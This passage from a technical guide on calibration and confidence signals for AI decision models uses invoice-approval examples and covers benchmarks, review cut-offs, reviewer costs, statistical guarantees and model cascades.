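Jev's calibration error on choice questions is 0.028 when the answers from 22 datasets are pooled, but three of those datasets supplied 63% of the answers. The average is 0.061 if every dataset counts equally. The error is 0.279 on the Emotion dataset and 0.165 on a reasoning test mostly in African languages. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its probabilities were generally least reliable on the datasets where it made the most errors (the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.83).

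A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models on 3,537 questions, many of which they had written or rewritten so that models could not have memorised them. OpenJev was more accurate than Intern-Decision but had a larger calibration error. OpenJev gave its most confident answers an average probability of about 0.97, but only about 87% of them were right.

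Pooling can mislead a developer choosing between models, as results from the Chinese Decision family show. Yan and Guo tested three models in the family, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 304,822 decisions from general knowledge, medicine, law and finance. The fourth column below averages the results for the four domains.

| Model | Accuracy | Pooled calibration error | Average of the four domains | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Excess area under the risk curve |
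|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 83.1% | 0.003 | 0.023 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 2B | 84.1% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 0.018 |
| 4B | 86.0% | 0.010 | 0.017 | 94.7% | 0.015 |

The largest model has the highest pooled calibration error, but its signal best separates errors from correct decisions, even when the measure accounts for the model's higher accuracy. A developer who picked the model with the lowest pooled calibration error would choose the worst of the three for sending doubtful cases to review.

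Pooling also distorts the comparison of the models' calibration, since the largest model is the best calibrated when each domain counts equally. Yan and Guo found that the smallest model was overconfident on general knowledge and underconfident on medicine and finance, and these opposite errors cancelled out when they pooled the decisions. This happened partly because they had corrected all four domains with a single temperature, which reduced the smallest model's pooled calibration error from 0.011 to 0.003 but raised its error on finance from 0.015 to 0.031.

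Even within one domain, a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a particular task. For the largest model, the calibration error was 0.029 on general knowledge as a whole but 0.226 on 3,151 questions about a product catalogue. If a company uses a model for several tasks, it needs a separate test for each.

### Good ranking with a bad cut-off

For yes/no questions, researchers often report an AUROC that measures how often a case whose right answer is "yes" gets a higher probability of yes than a case whose right answer is "no". This shows whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of case, not whether its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. A model can have a nearly perfect AUROC on this measure and still decide badly if the cut-off between yes and no is in the wrong place.

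In one of the tests by Deußer and colleagues, Jev had to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a language model's instructions. Its AUROC was 0.982. With a cut-off of 0.5, every text that Jev flagged was an attack, but it missed half of the attacks because their probabilities were below the cut-off.

Jev had the opposite problem when one request contained many yes/no questions whose correct answers were mostly "no". It gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, although "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time. Jev answers each question separately, so it has no information that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions on a list apply.

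A cut-off fitted to the task can fix much of this. On UNFAIR-ToS, a dataset of terms-of-service clauses, Jev checked each text for eight kinds of unfair clause. Its average AUROC was 0.994, but with a cut-off of 0.5 its F-score was only 0.50. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 training examples to choose a separate cut-off for each question, and the F-score on the test texts rose to 0.75. On German contract clauses, where the AUROC was 0.784, the same procedure left the F-score at 0.20 because the separation was too poor for any cut-off to fix.

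Moving the cut-off also changes which cases are doubtful. The median fitted cut-off for the 28 emotions was 0.86. With that cut-off, a case with a 0.85 probability of yes is very close to getting the other decision, while a case with 0.50 is far from it. Ranking by top probability would wrongly treat the 0.50 case as more doubtful, so the signal should be the distance from the fitted cut-off.

### Decisions in a sequence

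An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. To test calibration under these conditions, Deußer and colleagues had Jev play five text-based games. At every step, Jev chose from a list of legal actions, and a program supplied a reference action for comparison.

| Game | Steps matching the reference | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 90.0% | 0.101 |
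| TextWorld (text adventures) | 35.2% | 0.143 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 17.9% | 0.247 |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 29.9% | 0.395 |
| BabyAI-Text (moving around a grid) | 8.6% | 0.469 |

All five calibration errors are well above the error of 0.028 for single choice questions. Part of the gap on ALFWorld comes from the reference program, which searches for objects in a fixed order, so an equally good action can count as wrong.

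In Blackjack, Jev's probabilities still helped identify errors. When its top probability was at least 0.90, Jev chose the best action in 99.9% of 3,167 decisions. When it was below 0.60, Jev chose the best action in 72.7% of 1,926 decisions. Jev was underconfident in this lower group, but a player who reviewed those decisions would have found most of its mistakes.

On FrozenLake, the top probability averaged 0.70 for correct moves and 0.69 for wrong ones, so it could not identify errors. Calibration error is also a poor guide to whether a signal separates errors from correct moves. A player that picked one of the four moves at random had a calibration error of 0.030, because it gave every move a probability of 0.25 and 28% of its moves were correct.

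In Blackjack, the best action follows from the visible cards, but in FrozenLake the player has to work out where it might slide on the ice. When Deußer and colleagues added the possible landing places to each option, Jev's failure largely disappeared.

Mistakes also became more frequent as a game went on. In BabyAI-Text, Jev's choice matched the reference on 52% of first steps but only 7% of steps from the seventh onwards, because Jev kept repeating moves that had no effect. A test of opening decisions alone would miss this, so the sample for an agent should include decisions from the middle of real runs, including runs that have already gone wrong.

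### Comparing signals on the same decisions

Two models make different errors, so a difference in their AUROC reflects those errors as well as the quality of their signals. The comparison is easier to interpret when both signals are computed for the same answers, because the errors are then the same.

Before 2025, benchmarks of image classifiers generally found the top probability hard to beat. There is little recent evidence on the margin and the entropy. Mariya's comparison on medical exam questions slightly favoured the top probability over the margin. The larger tests from 2026 do not settle which signal works best, because each reported only one. Freyer and colleagues and Yan and Guo ranked answers by the top probability. Deußer and colleagues used Jev's rescaled confidence, which ranks answers in the same order as the top probability when the number of options is fixed. Tang and colleagues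 reported results for entropy.

The probe on the model's internal state that Alves and Vermeersch tested gave the clearest improvement, and it uses information other than the output probabilities. The margin and the entropy are calculated only from probabilities that the developer already has, so there is less reason to expect a large gain from them.

Testing them takes little effort, however. Deußer and colleagues published all of Jev's responses, and Freyer and colleagues published the probabilities for each question, so anyone can compute the missing comparisons without sending new requests. A developer with a stored sample can do the same. The usual method is to draw with replacement a new sample of the same size from the decisions, compute the AUROC of both signals on it, and record the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences shows whether one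 signal is reliably better.

The number of errors limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. Jev answered 1,273 medical questions but got only 149 wrong, and the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.880 to 0.920. Comparing two signals on the same answers is usually more precise, because chance variation affects both rankings in much the same way. If the interval for the difference in AUROC includes zero, the developer can compare the signals' error rates at the coverage the company plans to use, and keep the simpler signal if those are also about equal.

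## Errors made with high confidence

A signal that ranks errors well on average can still miss some of them. Suppose the invoice program gives 100 similar invoices a probability of 0.97 for "pay". Paying is right for 97 of them. The other three are duplicates that the company has already paid under different invoice numbers. The program's only inputs are the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record, and in those documents the duplicates look like the rest. The program is perfectly calibrated on this group, but no cut-off on the top probability, the margin or the entropy can separate the three errors from the 97 correct decisions, because all 100 invoices have the same values for these signals.

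A model's probabilities measure uncertainty given its own representation of the case, so they may not show when that representation is wrong or incomplete. With the duplicates, the deciding fact is missing from the input. An error can be just as hard to detect when the fact is in the input but barely affects the scores, when the model has learned a shortcut, when it answers a different question from the one asked, or when inputs or rules have changed since its training.

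### Pairs that differ in one fact

A developer can test whether a fact affects a decision by changing only that fact. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 7,800 generated cases, covering 13 types of task such as checking permissions and reconciling ledgers. A program computed each right answer, and a second program, written by someone who had not read the first, agreed on all of them. Each group contains two or more cases with different right answers, and in most groups only one deciding fact changes. A model solves a group only if it gets every case in it right. Zhuang and colleagues tested 40 decision models and 14 general language models, and added 32,233 cases from public test sets for comparison.

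In one pair, a customer wants a product whose price plus shipping is less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The price is 476.80.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping fee | 24.03 | 24.05 |
| Total | 500.83 | 500.85 |
| Right answer | Yes | No |
| Probability of yes, Perplexity Decider | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Probability of yes, SL-27B Instant | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Probability of yes, Clef 27B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
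| Probability of yes, GLM-5.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Perplexity Decider, a decision model from the search company Perplexity, answers yes both times. Its wrong answer has a top probability of 0.84 and a margin of 0.68. A review cut-off of 0.80 would let both answers through, and one of 0.90 would flag both. Clef answers no both times, with a top probability of 0.91. Only GLM-5.3, a language model that reasons before it answers, gets both right.

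Perplexity Decider correctly gives case A the higher probability of yes. Across 2,400 pairs of yes/no questions, it ranked the two questions correctly in 92.3% of pairs but answered both correctly in only 74.1%. Even the best single cut-off between yes and no, chosen with the answers already known, raised that share only to 74.2%. The rest of the case probably affects the probability much more than the deciding fact does, so each pair would need its own cut-off. Clef ranked 78.6% of the pairs correctly but answered both questions correctly in only 25.0%, the rate expected from random guessing.

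Pairs that depended on arithmetic were especially hard. Four models that answer in a single pass solved at most 5% of the pairs in which only the total price mattered.

Scoring by group also helps detect shortcuts that ordinary accuracy can miss. In one task, the model judges whether an edit to an agreement changes the outcome of a particular case. A rule that ignores the facts of the case gets 66.7% of the questions right but solves only 1 of 201 groups. In another task, the model judges whether a software call matches a user's request. Checking only whether the call has the required format gives the right answer 91.7% of the time. A model that had learned this shortcut could be just as confident in its wrong answers on the other 8.3%.

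### How many errors are confident

The benchmark also shows how often models are wrong with a top probability of at least 0.90. The last column is calculated from the figures of Zhuang and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Right among those | Share of all errors made at 0.90 or above | Confident errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-27B Instant | 86.4% | 75.3% | 97.4% | 14.6% | 20 |
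| Perplexity Decider | 83.4% | 77.1% | 92.9% | 33.2% | 55 |
| Kev 27B | 70.6% | 34.1% | 93.8% | 7.1% | 21 |
| JEV-27B | 70.3% | 47.4% | 88.9% | 17.8% | 53 |
| Clef 27B | 60.0% | 40.8% | 70.1% | 30.6% | 122 |

Kev 27B is about as accurate as JEV-27B, an open model that another developer trained partly on Jev's answers. If a company acted on every answer with a confidence of 0.90 or above, it would act on 21 errors per 1,000 cases with Kev and 53 with JEV-27B. Much of this difference arises because a score of 0.90 means something different for each model. With a separate cut-off for each type of task, chosen afterwards to keep errors at 5%, the company could act on about 35% of cases with either model. Perplexity Decider is much more accurate than Kev but makes more than twice as many confident errors.

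Extra reasoning on doubtful cases doesn't correct high-confidence errors. SL-27B AutoThink reasons when its initial top probability is below 0.90. It made 470 errors, compared with 1,064 for Instant, but it made about 142 of them with high confidence, compared with about 155 for Instant.

Zhuang and colleagues work at StartLux, which developed the two SL-27B models that lead the ranking. The second program protects against wrong answers in the benchmark but not against a choice of tasks that favors StartLux's models, so their lead needs an independent test. This objection applies less to the differences among other companies' models. All the models would probably make fewer confident errors in ordinary work, because many of the benchmark's cases are deliberately close to a limit.

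### Correct facts, wrong action

A model can also identify the deciding fact when asked about it and still choose the wrong action. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested this on 19,663 situations from simulated household tasks, text games, customer service and other agent work. In each situation, a model chose the next action from a list and answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. The model answered each question without seeing its other answers. The test covered 17 fast systems, most of them decision models, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model.

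Jev's results were:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All factual answers right | 66.0% | 17.3% |
| At least one factual answer wrong | 10.4% | 6.4% |

Jev had all the facts right in 73% of the cases where it chose a wrong action. For the six most accurate systems, this share ranged from 73% to 85%. Jev had all the facts right in 83% of situations, so most of its errors would occur in those situations even if reading made no difference. But it chose a wrong action more often when it had any facts wrong (38% of situations) than when it had them all right (21%). Some of the errors are also doubtful, because in the simulators 5% to 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the reference action.

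In natural cases, a model may also have lacked a fact that nobody asked about. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the facts fully determined the correct action. Each included an ordered list of rules and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held. Jev chose the correct action 79.1% of the time when given the full history and 100% of the time when given a short list of the facts. When code applied the rules to Jev's own factual answers, 99.6% of the actions were right.

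Jev made 251 errors on the full histories. In 125 of them, Jev applied a later rule whose condition was also true, and in 103, Jev acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. An invoice program might have a first rule to hold invoices from suppliers in a dispute and a second rule to pay invoices that match the purchase order. It would make the first kind of error if it paid a matching invoice from a supplier in a dispute. It would have good evidence that the invoice matched, but it should have applied the first rule.

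Jev's confidence did reveal many of these errors. Li and colleagues repeated the 38% of decisions with a confidence below 0.7, adding Jev's own factual answers to the request, and accuracy rose to 93.2%. Repeating every decision this way raised it to 96.8%, so the cut-off captured about four-fifths of the possible gain. The same cut-off would rarely flag a decision by Gemma-4-31B, whose confidence averaged 0.98 across the benchmark while its accuracy was 0.79.

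Li and colleagues also edited customer records so that company policy required a different action. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched comparisons they changed their action only 22% to 57% of the time.

### Missing definitions

A model may answer the wrong question when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. If another firm uses a similar name that is not on the list, this duty does not apply. A model that sees only the second clause says that it does, because it reads "Trademarks" in the ordinary sense. Nothing in the clause suggests a narrower meaning,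 so the model has no basis for lowering its confidence.

Wu and Xiao tested the effect with 761 multiple-choice questions about the invented vocabularies of a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong. They then sampled ten more answers to each question, and on 93 of the 229 all ten repeated the same mistake. For ordinary words with a new meaning, agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.56, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, which is slightly worse than chance.

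The original definitions raised accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, while a definition that the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 70.8%. Definitions also made Jev's confidence more informative, increasing its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.82, although they also changed which questions Jev got wrong. Systems that search long documents often leave definitions out. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, the search found the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The contract results are less certain than the others because a language model wrote the answer key. When two models checked 20 of its contract answers, both supported only 13.

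Misleading text can cause confident errors, just as missing text can. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that false context turned correct answers into wrong ones that models gave with high certainty.

Repeated sampling works better when a model's errors vary. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device Apple language model. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. Agreement among five answers had an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best signal that takes little compute on factual questions, and 0.11 higher on reasoning problems.

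### Changed inputs and changed rules

A model that is well calibrated in testing can become poorly calibrated when its inputs change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research that found calibration gets worse on shifted data even when accuracy partly holds up.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether calibration carries over to new kinds of data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence methods on some languages or subjects and tested them on others. When the language changed, the main method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. When the type of mathematics changed, a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a model's confidence on mathematics problems and improved its calibration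 on science and trivia questions, but gaps remained.

A change in the data can make a model underconfident instead of overconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which only the share of positive cases changes. Accuracy falls modestly, while the calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.15 because the model is now underconfident.

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect such changes. Zhuang and colleagues had a language model rewrite cases from an earlier version of their benchmark as e-mails, tickets or memos, keeping the facts the same. This changed 6% to 21% of answers, depending on the model, but the share of groups solved changed by at most 2.2 percentage points because new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out.

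A change in the rules can be even harder to detect. Suppose the company lowers its limit for procurement review from $25,000 to $10,000. A program trained on last year's decisions may still give "pay" a score of 0.97 on a $15,000 invoice. A novelty score won't flag the invoice either, because the program's training data includes thousands of similar ones.

### Checks that do not rely on confidence

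Before release, the developer can build pairs from real invoices by changing one fact that should reverse the decision, such as the amount, the bank account or the delivery date. If the program gives both versions the same answer, at least one answer is wrong, whatever its confidence. This complements the flip test, in which the answer should stay the same. But pairs only cover facts that someone thought of changing, so a developer who has never considered duplicate payments won't test for them. The results also don't give the error rate in ordinary work, where fewer decisions depend on a one-cent difference.

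Code can check a decision when the rule is explicit. One line can add 476.80 and 24.05 and compare the total with 500.84, and rule-based limit flags work the same way. For messy documents, a model can extract the facts and code can apply the rules, as in the generated situations of Li and colleagues. But if the model misreads a fact, the code will apply the rule to the wrong value. Many decisions also have no complete set of rules. On the natural situations, adding the correct factual answers to the request raised the accuracy of most fast systems by only 3 to 7 percentage points, because those facts were not enough to determine what to do next.

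A second model can catch errors that the first makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined cases where a model's own samples showed little uncertainty. In these cases, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

The gain depends on how different the models' errors are. In the test by Wu and Xiao, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 29% of the shared questions wrong. If its errors had been independent of GPT-6 Astra's, it would have been right on 71% of the questions Astra got wrong, and the disagreement would have exposed those errors. It was right on only 22% of them. Disagreement could expose a few more if the two models chose different wrong options. Li and colleagues found 141 situations in which all 14 reasonably accurate fast systems had the facts right but chose the wrong action,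 where none would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose the right action in 40% of those situations.

Models with different brand names may have the same weaknesses. Six of the decision models that Li and colleagues tested, including Clef and Perplexity Decider, start from the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B. JEV-27B was trained on Jev's answers, so it would be a questionable check on Jev. To test whether a second model would help, a developer can count how many of the first model's confident errors in a graded sample the second model gets right.

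### Auditing unflagged decisions

None of these checks covers every cause of error, so the company also needs to review a random sample of the decisions that no signal flagged. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994

The error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. When a sample of n decisions contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without an error.

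| Errors found in 300 decisions | Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Even when a sample contains no errors, many unflagged decisions may be wrong. If the company makes 100,000 of them a year, a 1% error rate means 1,000 wrong ones. A single error in the sample doesn't prove that the program's error rate is above the 1% target. If the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error 78% of the time.

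Random samples can easily miss a rare type of error. If one unflagged invoice in 500 is a duplicate and the program pays all the duplicates, a random sample of 300 unflagged invoices has a 55% chance of containing none of these errors. The company can take extra samples from groups where it expects trouble, such as new suppliers, and analyse them separately. It should also start a new sample after a change in policy, suppliers or model version, because the limit applies only to the mix of decisions that the reviewer sampled.

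The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. The reviewer cannot notice some errors without information that the program lacked, such as the payment history needed to find the duplicates.

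## Setting a threshold and correcting flagged decisions automatically

A company with a useful signal still has to choose a threshold below which the program doesn't act on its own answer, and decide what happens to the flagged decisions. The threshold depends on how much errors and reviews cost.

### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, a review costs 5, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the program is calibrated and its top probability is p₁, acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − p₁) × 100. Review is cheaper when

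1 − p₁ > 5/100

so the company should review decisions with a top probability below 0.95. In general, a decision deserves review when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, named after the author of a 1970 paper.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong in 10% of such cases, a review costs 5 plus an expected 10 for the errors that remain. Review is then worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 15%, so the cut-off drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

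| Top probability | Expected cost of acting | With a perfect reviewer | With a reviewer wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.52 | 48 | 5 | 15 |

The reviewer's error rate is unlikely to be the same for every case. A more realistic version uses the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer repairs and the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. Review pays when

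(1 − p₁) × repair rate − p₁ × spoiling rate > review cost / error cost

The cut-off is again about 0.85 with a repair rate of 60% and a spoiling rate of 5%. It drops to 0.47 if the repair rate is 20% and the spoiling rate is 12%, in which case the company should leave nearly everything to the program.

When errors differ in cost, there can be two cut-offs. Suppose, as before, that paying a fraudulent invoice costs 100 and holding a valid one costs 5, and that a phone call costing 2 would settle whether an invoice is fraudulent. Without the call, the program takes the cheaper action, so its expected cost is the smaller of 100q and 5(1 − q), where q is the chance of fraud. This is more than the cost of the call when q is between 2% and 60%. The program should pay the invoice when q is below this range, hold it when q is above, and ask someone to call the supplier when q is within it.

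Chow's rule applies a cut-off to each decision's chance of error, while many companies set a target for the average error rate among accepted decisions. The two can conflict. Suppose 900 decisions each have a 1% chance of error and 100 each have a 30% chance. Accepting all of them gives an average error rate of 3.9%, which meets a 5% target, but under Chow's rule with a 15% cut-off, the company would review the 100 riskier decisions.

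### Why the cut-off needs separate data

Chow's rule requires a calibrated probability, and a target for the average error rate requires a graded sample. A developer who picks the cut-off and measures the error rate on the same sample will usually understate the error rate, because the search favours cut-offs that did well on that sample by chance. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. No cut-off can lower its true error rate. But there is a 35% chance that the ten most confident decisions in the sample are all correct, and a cut-off just below them would then appear to eliminate errors.

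Rafe and Das measured the effect by choosing cut-offs in three ways, each aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among accepted decisions. They chose the first cut-off using the same decisions they scored and the second using separate decisions. For the third, they also required a statistical guarantee.

| Model and task | Accepted, same data | Accepted, separate data | Error rate with separate data | Accepted, with guarantee |
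|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, intents | 93% | 93% | 4.9% | 52.8% |
| Jev, office work | 13% | 17% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B codes, office work | 42% | 41% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B codes, office work | 28% | 38% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Kev-9B, office work | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Separate data confirmed the original estimate for Jev on the assistant's 150 intents, but most of Kev-9B's apparent coverage on the office work disappeared. Gemma accepted more decisions than expected but missed the target. Jev's 4.9% on intents is still an estimate, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 6.6%. A developer therefore needs two samples from the task in question, one to choose the cut-off and another to check it, because the same model could accept 93% of decisions on one task and only 17% on another.

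### What a guarantee costs

The guarantee means that, with at least 90% confidence, the true error rate among accepted decisions is no more than 5%. Rafe and Das used a method called Learn-then-Test:

1. Before seeing any data, list 50 candidate cut-offs.
2. For each candidate, count the decisions it would accept in the graded sample and the errors among them.
3. Calculate how likely it would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were 5%.
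4. Keep the candidates for which this probability is at most 0.2%, which is the permitted 10% divided by the 50 candidates.
5. Use the lowest cut-off that remains.

The division in step 4 makes the test stricter because each of the 50 candidates has a chance to pass by luck. A candidate that accepts 400 decisions passes only if at most 8 of them (2%) are wrong. A candidate with no errors still needs at least 122 accepted decisions, though 77 would be enough if the developer had listed five candidates instead of 50.

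The guaranteed cut-off reduced Jev's coverage of the intents from 93% to 52.8%, and its actual error rate was 0.9%, far below the target. For every 1,000 messages, the company would have to review about 400 more, and those would contain about 41 errors. A reviewer who is wrong in 10% of cases would make about 40 errors on the same messages, so the extra reviews would barely reduce the number of errors. A guarantee on accepted decisions does not cover the errors that remain after review.

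Gemma's codes got no guaranteed coverage on either task because its top probabilities are so close to 1 that the candidate cut-offs could not separate its safer decisions from the rest. Recalibrating the probabilities first might help. The guarantee assumes that future decisions come from the same mix as the graded sample, so it no longer holds when the suppliers or the policy change.

### Limited review capacity

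The cost rule may flag more decisions than the company can review. If the program flags 200 invoices a day and the reviewers can handle 180, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 1,000 after 50 working days. By then a flagged invoice waits more than five days for a review, and the delay has costs that the rule does not include.

The company can move the cut-off until the flags fit the available time. Suppose the reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, so the cost rule puts the cut-off at 0.85, but the company only has time to review decisions below 0.70. A decision at 0.70 has an expected error cost of 30. A review reduces that to 10 and costs 5. One more review slot would therefore save the company about 15, so it has a reason to hire another reviewer if a slot costs less than that.

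If some errors cost more than others, reviewers should start with the decisions with the largest expected loss, not those with the lowest confidence. For example, if a wrong payment loses the whole amount, a $200 invoice with a top probability of 0.52 has an expected loss of $96, while a $45,000 invoice at 0.97 has an expected loss of $1,350.

Reviewing a fixed number of cases every day keeps the workload steady, but the cut-off then varies from day to day. On a day with many unfamiliar invoices, the 180 worst cases may not include all the risky ones, and any error rate measured with a fixed cut-off no longer applies.

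### Unequal results for different groups

A single cut-off can meet its target overall and still fail for one group. Suppose the company receives invoices from established and new suppliers, and the program's confidence separates errors well only for the established ones:

| | Established suppliers | New suppliers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error rate without a cut-off | 10% | 20% | 12% |
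| Accepted without review | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Errors among accepted | 14 (2%) | 20 (20%) | 34 (4.25%) |

The cut-off reduces the overall error rate among accepted invoices from 12% to 4.25%, but doesn't change the rate for new suppliers. Half of new suppliers' invoices also wait for a review, compared with one in eight for established suppliers. Accepted invoices from new suppliers were twice as likely to be wrong as those from established suppliers before the cut-off, and are ten times as likely after it.

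A separate cut-off for each group can equalise the error rates if the signal ranks errors within each group. In this example, the signal doesn't rank errors among new suppliers' invoices, so the company can reach 5% only by reviewing all of them, which makes the delays more unequal. The company has to choose between equal error rates and equal waiting times. It also needs enough graded decisions from each group to measure either.

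The groups can also be valid and invalid cases. In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang and colleagues compared accuracy on cases with a deliberate problem and cases without one. Kev 27B got 77.5% of the problem cases right but only 56.5% of the valid ones, and Clef 27B got 76.7% and 32.7%. If a company used such a model to approve payments, most of its errors could affect suppliers who had done nothing wrong, especially if valid invoices were far more common than invalid ones. Perplexity Decider got 80.9% of both kinds of case right.

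### When a stronger model helps

Instead of going straight to a person, a flagged decision can go to a second model. Call the model that answers first the starting model and the one that receives the flagged cases the backup model. The starting model's answers stand on all the other cases, so only the escalated cases can change the overall accuracy:

accuracy of the cascade = accuracy of the starting model + e × d

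Here e is the share of cases escalated, and d is the backup model's accuracy minus the starting model's accuracy on those cases. A backup model that is more accurate overall therefore adds nothing if it fails on the same difficult cases.

One of the cascades that Rafe and Das tested started with this-that-model-1.0, a small open decision model, and escalated to Jev. On the 600 messages that matched one of the assistant's intents, the small model alone got 518 right, or 86.3%. The cascade escalated a quarter of the messages, about 150, and got 556 right, or 92.7%. Jev therefore got 38 more of the escalated messages right than the small model did, a gain of about 25 percentage points on that quarter and about 6.4 points overall.

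Jev alone was right on 548 of the 600 messages, 8 fewer than the cascade. Both systems use Jev's answer on the escalated messages, so the whole difference comes from the other 450, where the small model did slightly better than Jev. A cascade can beat its backup model only if the starting model is more accurate on the cases it keeps. The small model had an advantage here because its developers adapted it from a model trained on examples of these same intents. The cascade's gain over Jev could be chance, since its 95% interval, −0.7 to 2.8 points, includes zero.

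The financial saving is clearer. If every case costs the same to process, the cost of the cascade relative to using the backup model for everything is

(cost of the starting model / cost of the backup model) + e

The cascade from the small model to Jev cost 43% as much as Jev alone. Kev-9B costs about 52% as much as Jev on this task and escalated 56% of the messages, so its cascade cost 8% more than Jev alone. It was also no more accurate than Jev.

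| Starting model and backup model | Task | Starting model alone | Backup model alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost relative to backup model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this-that-model-1.0, Jev | Intents | 86.3% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 25% | 0.43 |
| this-that-model-1.0, Gemma-4-31B | Intents | 86.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Jev, Gemma-4-31B | Intents | 91.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 26% | 0.64 |
| Kev-9B, Jev | Intents | 85.0% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 56% | 1.08 |
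| Jev, Gemma-4-31B | Office work | 73.2% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Nimble-9B, Jev | Office work | 68.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 86% | 7.55 |

No cascade that ended in Jev or Gemma beat the better of its two models by more than chance could explain. Rafe and Das found clear gains in only two other cascades, and both combined weak models. One was 5.3 points more accurate on the intents than its better model, but its accuracy of 73.8% was far below that of Jev alone. The other, on the office work, cost 2.31 times as much as its backup model and was less accurate than Jev. Cascades are therefore mainly a way to get a good model's accuracy for less money.

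Escalation also makes some answers slower. The cascade from the small model to Jev had a median response time of 153 milliseconds, about the same as Jev alone, but its slowest 5% of requests took at least 320 milliseconds, compared with 212 for Jev. Since neither model could reject a message in these cascades, every out-of-scope message still went to one of the 150 handlers.

With enough labelled examples, a company may not need a cascade. DeBERTa-v3-large, a conventional classifier with fewer than half a billion parameters, reached 95.3% on the intents after training on them, slightly more than any of these cascades. It took about 58 milliseconds per request.

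The cost rule also applies to a backup model. Each call costs a small fraction of a cent, so the review cost is nearly negligible, and the company should escalate whenever the backup model is more likely to be right than the starting model. The relevant accuracy is the backup model's accuracy on cases with a similar score from the starting model, which a developer can measure on a graded sample.

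### Reasoning only about doubtful cases

A model can also serve as its own backup by using more computation on doubtful cases. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoThink models that do this. The model first reads the request once and computes a probability for each option. If the top probability is at least 0.9, it returns that option. Otherwise it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and computes the probabilities again. The final probabilities weight the new values at 75% and the original ones at 25%.

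In one example, a policy sends every export request under a legal hold to a human reviewer, except when the export has fewer than 100 records. A further rule approves small exports from people with few recent ones. The request was for 8 records under a legal hold, so the right answer was "approve". The model's initial probabilities were 0.567 for "escalate", 0.408 for "approve" and 0.026 for "deny". Because 0.567 is below 0.9, it wrote 159 tokens of reasoning, in which it applied the exception, and its new probability for "approve" was 0.995. The final value was

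0.25 × 0.408 + 0.75 × 0.995 = 0.848

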